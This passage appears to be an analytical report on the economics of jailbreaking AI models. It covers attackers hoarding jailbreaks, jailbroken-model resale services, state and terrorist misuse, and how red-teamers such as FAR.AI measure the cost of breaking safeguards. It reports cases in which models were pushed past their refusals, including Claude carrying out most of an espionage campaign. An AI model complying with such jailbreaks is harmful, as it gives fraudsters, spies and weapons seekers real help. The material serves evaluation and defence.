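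The effect of higher rewards varied greatly with the kind of flaw. For each 1% increase in the average reward, discoveries rose by about 7.2% in the most sensitive products, 1.3% for reports of exceptional quality and 0.24% for severe flaws in general. The 7.2% figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.2% to 32%.

A strong response on the hardest targets fits the game's prediction for searchers near their threshold. The comparison is loose because Google counted flaws found, not hours worked, and some of the talent may have come from other companies' programmes. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think most participants come across flaws while using Google's products and care little about the size of the reward, whereas professionals go where the pay is better. If jailbreakers are similar,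 a larger payoff may attract only a few more attackers, but highly skilled ones.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

In the race, the attacker uses the flaw as soon as he finds it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that he may gain more by waiting, because a jailbreak that works on a future model could be worth much more.

The calculation sets two trends against each other. A stored jailbreak may stop working, because the developer improves its safeguards or somebody else finds and reports the same method. If its half-life is h months, the chance that it still works after a delay of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Meanwhile the models improve. The essay assumes that each doubling of their capability, which takes τ months, adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so that a crime worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after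 two. The expected value of waiting is

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

which is highest at

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ,

or at zero if that is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, roughly the time in which the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling, according to the evaluation organisation METR. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and would be worth about four times as much, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

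The attacks that companies see today may therefore understate what attackers can do. Attackers might be holding back their best jailbreaks, and a safeguard that looks strong might fail when a model worth attacking appears. The essay adds that many people with the necessary skills may not have started, because current models are too weak to help them. The race game leads to the same conclusion even if nobody is holding back jailbreaks, since the best choice for these people is to make no effort until the payoff crosses the threshold.

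The best delay depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to just over four months if the half-life is six months, and if the half-life is below about three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. If value doubles along with capability instead of growing by a fixed amount, the attacker should wait indefinitely when h is longer than τ and use the jailbreak at once when h is shorter.

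A further assumption is that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev address this point for software exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw. They distinguish an exploit's persistence, the chance that it survives a year unused, from its stealth, the chance that it survives a year in which its owner uses it. High persistence is a reason to wait, while high stealth is a reason to act now because the owner can probably use the exploit again.

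They illustrate this with a die that sets the stakes each year at between 1 and 6. An owner whose exploit has a 10% chance of lasting the year should use it whatever the roll. If the exploit is certain to last while unused but has only a 50% chance of surviving use, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. Rare but enormous stakes justify even more patience. By this reasoning, a fraudster whose jailbreak goes unnoticed has no reason to save it, while a government with one that the developer would spot immediately might keep it for a crisis.

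### How long a stored jailbreak lasts

Governments stockpile "zero-days", exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and these can last for years. RAND researchers reported in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the zero-days in their collection survived an average of 6.9 years. Other people independently found about 5.7% of them each year. The collection was small and may not have been typical, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a seller of exploits put the average closer to one year. RAND has estimated that maintaining a stockpile of at least five working cyber weapons would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years.

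Jailbreaks probably don't last as long as software exploits. When a software company fixes a flaw, many customers are slow to install the update, and attackers keep exploiting the flaw against them. The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for all users at once.

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Even so, the drop over two releases suggests that jailbreaks other people know about soon stop working. One that its owner has never used or shared might last longer, because the developer has had no example to train against.

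A new model can also make stockpiled jailbreaks less effective by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 small models and tried the same jailbreaks on each. They compared 91 attack templates, each of which can carry many different requests. When they repeated only the later training that teaches refusal, the best template for one model was still the best for its counterpart in 67% of comparisons. When they also repeated the original training on text with a different random starting point, the figure dropped to 27%. Yet the prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on another trained from scratch on the same data. An attacker who had saved several good jailbreaks would therefore lose little unless the developer also improved the safety training. The models were far smaller than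 commercial ones, but the result suggests that better safeguards reduce a stockpile's usefulness more than a new model alone does.

AI may shorten the time that a stored exploit keeps working. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what it involved, before the public fix was available. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, more searching makes an unused exploit less likely to keep working, so owners use their exploits sooner. Progress in AI thus increases both the reward and the risk of waiting, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for jailbreaks.

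### Whether attackers are that patient

The delayed-use model assumes that attackers plan ahead, as some states do. China extends the life of its exploits by investing more in them and by using them after the flaw has become public, according to *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study. Axelrod and Iliev compared their model with four historical cases and thought that three fitted it. One was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four zero-days, any of which might have stopped working, and its makers used it promptly. The exception was China's halt to rare-earth mineral exports in 2010, an economic weapon that Axelrod and Iliev believe China should have saved for a more important dispute. They had to guess at the stakes and what each government expected, so three matches out of four are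 weak support for the model.

Ordinary criminals have less reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev note that a thief with stolen card details faces roughly constant stakes, so his best policy is to use the details as soon as he can and for as long as he can. The essay's argument applies to a criminal only if better models would greatly increase his earnings and he can afford to go without the money until they arrive.

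Chatbot logs don't settle whether attackers hold jailbreaks in reserve. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than normal conversations and that their complexity had stayed stable over time. The study attributes this to the limits of human ingenuity, but the logs would look the same if skilled attackers were holding back their best methods. A burst of sophisticated attacks within hours of a major release, too soon for anyone to have developed them, would be better evidence of hoarding. For now, it seems reasonable to suspect that a few well-funded groups are hoarding jailbreaks, but not to assume that most attackers are.

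### Attackers limited by their budgets

For a terrorist, resources matter instead of the payoff v. If his budget is B and he spends all of it, his effort is B/c and his chance of winning the race is

p = rB / (rB + cm).

An attacker with a fixed budget of $9,000 and the same starting values as before wins 90% of the time, just like the profit-seeker with $100,000 a week at stake. When the defender raises m to 100, the profit-seeker gives up, but the attacker with the fixed budget carries on and succeeds 8% of the time. Cutting his chance to 1% would take an m of 891. There is no threshold at which he stops, and once his chance is small, halving it again requires roughly doubling the defender's discovery rate.

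Skill matters as much as money in this formula. A novice who searches a hundredth as productively as an expert has an 8% chance against the original defence. The expert has the same chance against a defence that finds flaws a hundred times faster. Anything that makes novices more productive, such as a tool that automates the search, offsets the defender's improvements in the same proportion.

Profit-seekers are also limited by their budgets. A fraudster with $500 in savings can't spend $9,000 on a search, however large the prize, unless he finds partners or a lender. He spends the smaller of what the payoff justifies and what he can afford, so once the payoff justifies more than his budget, raising it further doesn't make him spend more.

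A state can afford far more, but it may run short of people who can find exploits. DeSombre Bernsen writes that the United States depends on foreign talent for its zero-days and that its purchasing system favours large contractors and very expensive exploits. When a target becomes more valuable, a buyer in that position may pay more for an exploit well before more people can find one.

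## What real attackers spend on getting past AI safeguards

A criminal who wants help from a well-defended model can pay someone who has already got past its safeguards, and the going rate is low.

### Subscriptions to jailbroken models

In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown described Kriminal, an AI service that anyone could find through Google. Its paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Kriminal advertises its own uncensored model, but according to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, most of its answers come from xAI's model, Grok. Kriminal's operators rent access to Grok, add a jailbreak and resell the result.

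A message to the Grok-based service costs 10 cents, and one to an option based on Claude costs 15 cents, probably because Claude costs the operators more. The price doesn't depend on what the customer wants to do with the answer, so a fraudster who expects to make $50,000 from it pays the same as one who expects to make $50. Subscription prices therefore show the most a customer has to spend if the service works for his purpose, but not how much he would be willing to spend.

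They also don't show what it cost to find the jailbreak, because the operators can spread that cost over all their customers. Kriminal claims 2,300 active users, so if the jailbreak took a hypothetical $5,000 worth of work, that would be about $2 per user. The user count is doubtful, though. Kriminal's homepage also lists 18,400 messages, or eight per user, which would have brought in only $1,840 at 10 cents each. Subscribers who didn't use up their allowance would have paid more per message, but either most customers hardly used the service or the operators made the numbers up.

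Kriminal's $12.99 subscription is good evidence that some commercial models are cheap to misuse, but weak evidence about the best-defended ones. ThreatDown presents Kriminal as cheap access to frontier AI (the most capable models), but the models named in Kriminal's code include Grok 3 and Llama 3.3, which were well behind the leaders by August 2026. ThreatDown couldn't tell how the operators got access to Claude.

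Other services charge far more. FraudGPT appeared in 2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, according to Rapid7 (2026). Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* prices a rival, whose creator claims to have built his own models, at $300 a month. SC Media UK's *Jailbroken AI Tools sold on BreachForums* reports prices of up to $5,000. The expensive products don't seem to give access to anything more dangerous. Rapid7 found that most FraudGPT customers use it for routine fraud, such as writing scam messages, and that it has become another wrapper around jailbroken commercial models.

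Some sellers of jailbroken models are scammers. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* recounts how the security company's researchers tried to buy FraudGPT from a man who asked for cryptocurrency but had no working product. He had already taken money from other would-be customers. His price was evidence of what people would pay for a jailbroken model, but not of what it costs to make one.

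### A $4 key and three months of work

Cato Networks (2026) followed a seller calling himself Trim from his first advertisement of his skills to a finished product. In March 2026, he posted a guide to misusing Claude Opus on a Russian cybercrime forum. By June, he was marketing a service that uses off-the-shelf models to look for weaknesses in websites. According to an article on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*), he offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from the service.

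Trim told forum readers that an illegal reseller would sell them access to Claude for $4. CybelAngel's *Cyber Roundup* (2026) describes his whole product as built on a $4 key, but this leaves out his main expense, his own time. If he valued his time at only $1,000 a month, three months of work would have cost him $3,000, or 750 times the price of the key. He evidently expected to earn it back from many customers, but he was still giving access away and hadn't yet shown that anyone would pay.

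Google has also seen attackers seek anonymous access to premium models through intermediaries, with automated systems that open new accounts and exploit free trials. Some attackers may pay less for a leading model than honest customers do. This trade in access also makes account bans less effective, because a replacement account may cost only a few dollars.

Until recently, many criminals had little reason to spend even that much. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) says restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics had held them back. If a fraud already works, a jailbroken model is worth only the labour it saves or the extra victims it brings in, which may be a small part of what the fraud earns. Researchers told Axios that all three barriers were starting to fall. Criminals can also avoid paying a jailbreaker by downloading open models without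 refusals. ThreatDown says people downloaded such models more than 22 million times in a 30-day period.

### Cheap attacks on many targets

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Attackers across several sectors were using software, designed to test companies' defences, that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in. The NCSC said costs had fallen largely because attackers could combine this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

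Attackers who use an open model may spend almost nothing on getting past safeguards, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks needn't mean anyone is working harder on jailbreaks. The NCSC also found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The advantage of the AI tools is that they are fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale.

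These are scalable attacks in Herley's sense. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want. If payoffs stay the same while costs fall, more targets will become worth attacking.

Attackers with very different aims and budgets use the same tools. One of the tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. A state can afford a more expensive tool but has no reason to buy one when a cheap one is good enough. It may still spend far more than a criminal on choosing targets and using what it steals.

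### A state that used an ordinary product

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a clearer case of a wealthy attacker using a widely available model. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state got past Claude's safeguards and used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

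Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. If people had to do only a tenth to a fifth of the usual work for each target, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. For a government with a limited number of skilled hackers, that extra capacity could be worth much more than the price of the accounts.

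The group also took a risk by using a hosted model, which let an American company see what it was doing. It lost both its accounts and its secrecy. A state willing to spend heavily on avoiding detection could have run an open model on its own computers. Perhaps Claude was enough better than an open model to justify the risk, or the group may have underestimated Anthropic's monitoring. Nobody outside the group knows how long it took to get past the safeguards, so we can't tell from this case whether the group tried harder because its targets were valuable.

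### Boko Haram's AI teams

Some extremists are known to spend almost nothing. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW they had seen extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who can't or won't pay for a whole subscription may still intend to do great harm.

Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, made a much larger effort. For her 2026 report "God has helped us, and so will AI", Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had set up AI units, which managed paid accounts with several companies and answered commanders' questions. They also described using AI to plan attacks, repair weapons and improve explosives.

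The Islamic State gave an allied faction encrypted laptops and subscriptions, and the AI teams had five to 20 members each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Foreign operatives ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The models sometimes refused requests, but former members described the refusals as manageable. When a model refused or a company blocked an account, trained users could ask outside trainers for help or switch to another account or model.

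The accounts probably cost little. If each member of a team of 20 had a $20 monthly subscription with three different companies, the bill would be $1,200 a month. The trainers' and team members' time must have been worth more, but they spent most of it using AI and teaching others to use it, and getting past safeguards was one part of that work.

Money is also a poor measure of what the group would give up. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot* reports that one faction used AI to work out how to jump over trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A group that accepts such losses for a new tactic is unlikely to abandon a useful model because a jailbreak takes another week.

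Boko Haram's effort does not seem to have risen with the harm it hoped to cause. Some former members said the group had considered weapons that could kill many people, but Juelich found that its use of AI remained conventional. The units were a general investment in a tool that helped with many everyday problems, so they don't show how much more the group would spend to get help with a biological weapon.

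The study relies on the memories of former members, and most of the AI use they described dates from 2024. Companies say their safeguards have improved since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same approaches still work. She also did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities. Her interviews are still unusual evidence because they include attackers whom the AI companies may never have noticed.

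### Five months for $6.3 billion

Of these cases, the one that took attackers the most effort was a theft in which jailbreaks mattered little. In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in crypto history. According to Binance's account, as summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June and included a fake job interview with an engineer. On 20 October, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

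This was a targeted attack in Herley's sense, on an unusually rich victim, but the effort was still small compared with the prize. A team of 100 people at $200,000 a year each would have cost about $8 million over five months, little more than a thousandth of what the hackers took. By contrast, an attacker in Majumdar and Chavan's game may spend up to a quarter of what success is worth.

That comparison overstates the return on the theft. The hackers couldn't have known in June that they would get $6.3 billion, and their employers also have to pay for operations that fail. They must then turn the stolen cryptocurrency into money they can spend. The attackers' effort should depend on the payoff they expected at the start, which nobody else knows. The public heard about this operation because it succeeded on an enormous scale, so it probably earned far more than a typical one.

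Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the only novelty was the hackers' use of the victim's AI. He said the other steps were familiar and "none of it required a model". The hackers may still have used AI to do those steps faster. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But he is probably right that a skilled and patient team could have done most of the attack without AI.

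Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, puts more emphasis on attackers' use of AI. He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). The two views are compatible, since AI could make small thefts much more common without helping the best hackers much.

If Segal is right, the $6.3 billion is the payoff of the whole theft, but a jailbreak is worth only what it adds to the attacker's chance of success, plus any labour it saves. Even so, a jailbroken model that raised the chance of success from 10% to 11% would add $63 million to the expected gain. A group expecting that much could afford to spend millions on a jailbreak, provided that no cheaper tool would do the same job. No public evidence shows that the Binance hackers did so, or that the company's internal AI tool had safeguards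 that were hard to overcome.

### The attackers nobody sees

Most of these cases became public because somebody caught the attackers, found their advertisements or suffered a large loss. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open models or other providers. Anthropic's reports therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

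The effect could be large. If there were 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and a company detected half of the careless but only 5% of the careful, it would find 50 careless attackers and five careful ones. Anyone relying on its reports would think careful attackers made up about 9% of the total instead of half. The NCSC's cases may have a similar bias, because the NCSC says current automated tools are "noisy" and easy to detect.

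People who tried and gave up are also missing. Someone stopped by a safeguard after two days may never appear in a report, while someone who succeeds in ten minutes and commits a crime might. Attacks therefore seem to take less effort than they do for most people who attempt them. Careful attackers who spend a lot and escape notice have the opposite effect, and no public data show which group is larger.

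Even a complete list of successful attacks would be hard to interpret, because an attacker willing to spend $100,000 will spend only $13 if a $13 subscription gives him what he wants. His low spending is evidence of a weak safeguard, or of an easy way around a strong one, but it reveals very little about his motivation. To learn whether he would spend more for a larger payoff, researchers would have to see what he does when the cheap route fails.

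Anthropic's more recent cases do not settle the question either. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to biological misuse and weapons development. Only one case involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers out, but attackers also had less opportunity to use these models, because Fable 5 was released only in June and Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations. Many attackers may also have found older models good enough, and some who used Fable 5 may have escaped detection.

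Evidence of expensive attacks on the models themselves is even scarcer. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (February 2026) said that the company had not observed state-backed hackers attacking leading models directly, but had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy a model's abilities, which have obvious commercial value. The lack of observed state attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a state that invested heavily in such an attack would also have invested in hiding it.

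## The price of a jailbreak and how it is measured

A criminal who rents a jailbroken model for $13 a month pays only a small share of the cost of breaking it. Testers estimate the full cost by attacking models themselves and recording the resources they use. But many publish only a success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack.

### What a success rate leaves out

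Suppose one model writes a defamatory article about a public figure on the first request, and another refuses nine times before complying. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test allowing ten attempts would score both at 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

A low success rate can also mislead, because the testers may not have tried very hard. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Earlier testers had reported that almost no attacks on the same defences succeeded.

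How well a low success rate protects a model also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons requests was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts to succeed against Gemini and 71 against Astra.

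### How success grows with more attempts

Some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of an attacker's requests and a 0.1% chance on the other half, for an average of about 5%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has answers to nearly all of the easy half but only about 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. If every request had a 5% chance per attempt, the attacker would have answers to more than 99%.

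Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how the share of requests that a model never answers shrinks with the number of attempts, k. Without a strong attack, they found that it falls roughly as

C / k^ν,

where C and ν depend on the model and the requests. If ν is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unanswered share to a tenth. A strong attack on a weak model adds a factor of e^(−μk), which makes the share fall much faster. Halder and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the safest requests. If the model is almost certain to refuse some of them every time, progress stays slow. If the attack gives even the safest request some real chance of an answer, persistence soon pays off. A stronger OpenAI model kept to the slower pattern even under attack.

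In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both parts of this account. In his experiments, ν rises slowly as attempts accumulate, and he thinks the apparent switch to faster growth may come from using a limited set of test requests. He fitted his own five-parameter model to the results of up to 100 variants of each request, mostly with 300 answers per variant. It predicted the results of 10,000 variants with one answer each, on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. If he is right, a developer who assumes a constant ν will overestimate how well a language model withstands a long attack. His method could also let testers predict the effect of trying many more variants than they have tested. But his fits used up to 30,000 answers per request, and his model doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

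Repeated jailbreak attempts can be cheap. At 5 cents each, 10,000 attempts cost $500. But on a hosted model, each attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice the attacker.

### Hours, dollars and compute

Counting the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model captures the human ingenuity involved. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. But the result depends on the expert, and hours become less informative as software takes over the search for jailbreaks.

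Dollars are easier to compare with an attacker's budget. But when testers count only what the developer charges for access, the result depends on that price as well as on the safeguards. A developer that halved its prices would halve the measured cost of jailbreaking its model, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires, doesn't depend on prices or the type of chip. This measure suits attacks that run automatically on open models, but it leaves out human effort, and outsiders can't calculate it accurately for a hosted model whose size the developer keeps secret.

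### 1,500 attacks on four models

The most detailed dollar figures come from FAR.AI, which tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of these attacks changed in response to a model's answers.

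Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half were for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and in the other half the harmful purpose was explicit. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both rounds were run on all 72 requests and had to succeed on at least 75% of them, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

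| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals count attacks that were universal in at least one domain. The expert's advantage is larger than the totals suggest, because there were only half as many expert candidates as random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert didn't tailor the candidates to any particular model, so a determined expert could probably do better.

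The combinations of model and domain that failed most often under random attacks also failed most often under the expert's, so the expert did not seem to find different weaknesses. This is encouraging for developers, since cheap automated testing can show them where to look.

A newer model wasn't always better protected. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more in the other four domains. FAR.AI also sent each model the harmful requests without a jailbreak, up to ten times each. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, while Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one and Fable 5 answered none.

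Automated graders classified the answers as successes or failures. People checked a sample of 600 and found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher.

The problem could be worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would have scored only 67%, below the 75% bar. Ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 reached the bar, so the misses can't have been spread evenly. Biology also seems to have had stronger filters. With no jailbreak in use, the providers' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of the technical biology requests before the model could answer. The lack of biology jailbreaks in the random search probably reflects real protection, but the graders' misses may make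 that protection look stronger than it is.

### From attempts to dollars

To estimate what an attacker would spend, FAR.AI uses a formula that is approximately

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The imagined attacker works through the candidates in random order. He tries each on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. He tests the others on 103 requests, including the first eight, and stops when one proves universal. The larger test is meant to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

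Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes the quick test. (These numbers are invented.) The attacker tries 50 candidates on average. Each takes eight attempts, plus another 95 for one in ten, which averages 17.5. His expected cost is

$0.05 × 50 × 17.5 = $43.75.

If the attacker skipped the quick test and tried every candidate on 103 requests, he would spend $257.50. FAR.AI estimates that the quick test makes the search about five to eleven times cheaper. An attacker can therefore cut his costs by planning the search better, even if the safeguards stay the same.

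The full formula also raises the estimated cost when the working candidates resemble one another. In the example, if they came in identical pairs, the estimate would double to $87.50. FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. The similarity matters to a developer, who may be able to fix all ten versions at once. The adjustment is less convincing as part of the attacker's cost, because someone choosing at random from a fixed list finds a working candidate just as soon whether or not the working candidates are alike.

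### Two sets of prices

The leaderboard's best-known prices are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI calculated these averages by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, so the estimated cost of finding the first one is more relevant. FAR.AI reports this estimate separately for each domain.

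| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two methods can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24. In the table, cyber costs $206, the most of any domain in which the search found a jailbreak for Grok. The cyber jailbreaks may have been numerous but similar, or may have barely passed the 75% bar. Either would raise the estimate in the table without affecting the average. So the $24 figure doesn't establish that Grok protects cyber less well than chemistry.

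The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures. Timm and colleagues recalculated each model's median cost across five domains, using different rules for the quick test. The median ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Grok was cheaper to jailbreak under every set of rules. No attack on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded under any of them.

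### What the $14,200 figure means

If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero, so FAR.AI uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that at most about three in every 1,000 would work. An attacker drawing from the same collection would then have to try at least 333 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200 or more.

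This lower bound depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 candidates without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher, even with the same safeguards. If it had stopped after 100, the bound would have been about $1,420. FAR.AI says that the cost of breaking the models varies by more than a hundredfold. With the shorter search, it could have claimed only about a 24-fold difference, based on its headline average for Grok.

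The bound is also the same in every cell without a success, even though the models' prices differ, so it can't rank those cells. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same entry for biology because the random search failed on both, but one could be far harder to break than the other. The bound also can't show whether Fable 5 protects biology better than explosives.

A cleverer search might cost much less than $14,200. FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from a model's responses. These attacks cost more to run but can be especially effective against well-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

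### What the bill leaves out

FAR.AI's estimates cover the fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. If building those tools cost $100,000, an invented figure, the first chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5 would cost the builder $100,102, while someone who received the tools for free would pay $102. An attacker without the tools might find a working jailbreak by luck or on a forum and pay less than $102.

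The formula has no term for account bans or the risk of arrest, and the estimates also leave out a red-teamer's wages. On Grok 4.5, an expert whose candidates work 77% of the time would rarely need to try more than a few, so fees might be a small part of the total cost.

FAR.AI has a stronger case when it uses the results to set minimum requirements. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences against common jailbreaks. No known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks should reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several leading developers already use such defences, so a model that fails the standard is less secure than existing methods could make it. Because the standard covers only common jailbreaks, a model that meets it may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

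FAR.AI can set this floor without deciding how much a jailbreak should cost. The test uses the same 75% bar in every domain, so it doesn't require stronger protection where the possible harm is greater.

### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure cost in compute. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. The researchers add up the operations in an attack and record how many it takes, on average, before attacks have succeeded on half of the harmful requests.

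They tested ten open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. One of their attacks reused ready-made wording, while another ran a mathematical search that needed access to the model's weights. Against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the ready-made attack took 8 trillion operations to reach the halfway mark and the search took 20 trillion. Against a version about 15 times as large, they took 23 trillion and 400 trillion.

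Most of the 20-fold rise in the cost of the expensive attack comes from the model's size, because each step requires about 15 times as much computation on a model 15 times as large. The attacker does have to pay for that computation, but the increase isn't a sign that the larger model is much better at refusing. The cheap attack's cost less than tripled, and the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

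Further training sometimes reduced the computation an attack needed. For one family of models, the less computationally intensive attack took 52 trillion operations after the first stage of instruction-following training, 41 trillion after the second and 26 trillion after the third. In another comparison, extra safety training increased the computation needed for that attack by about 16% but made the model more vulnerable to the more intensive one.

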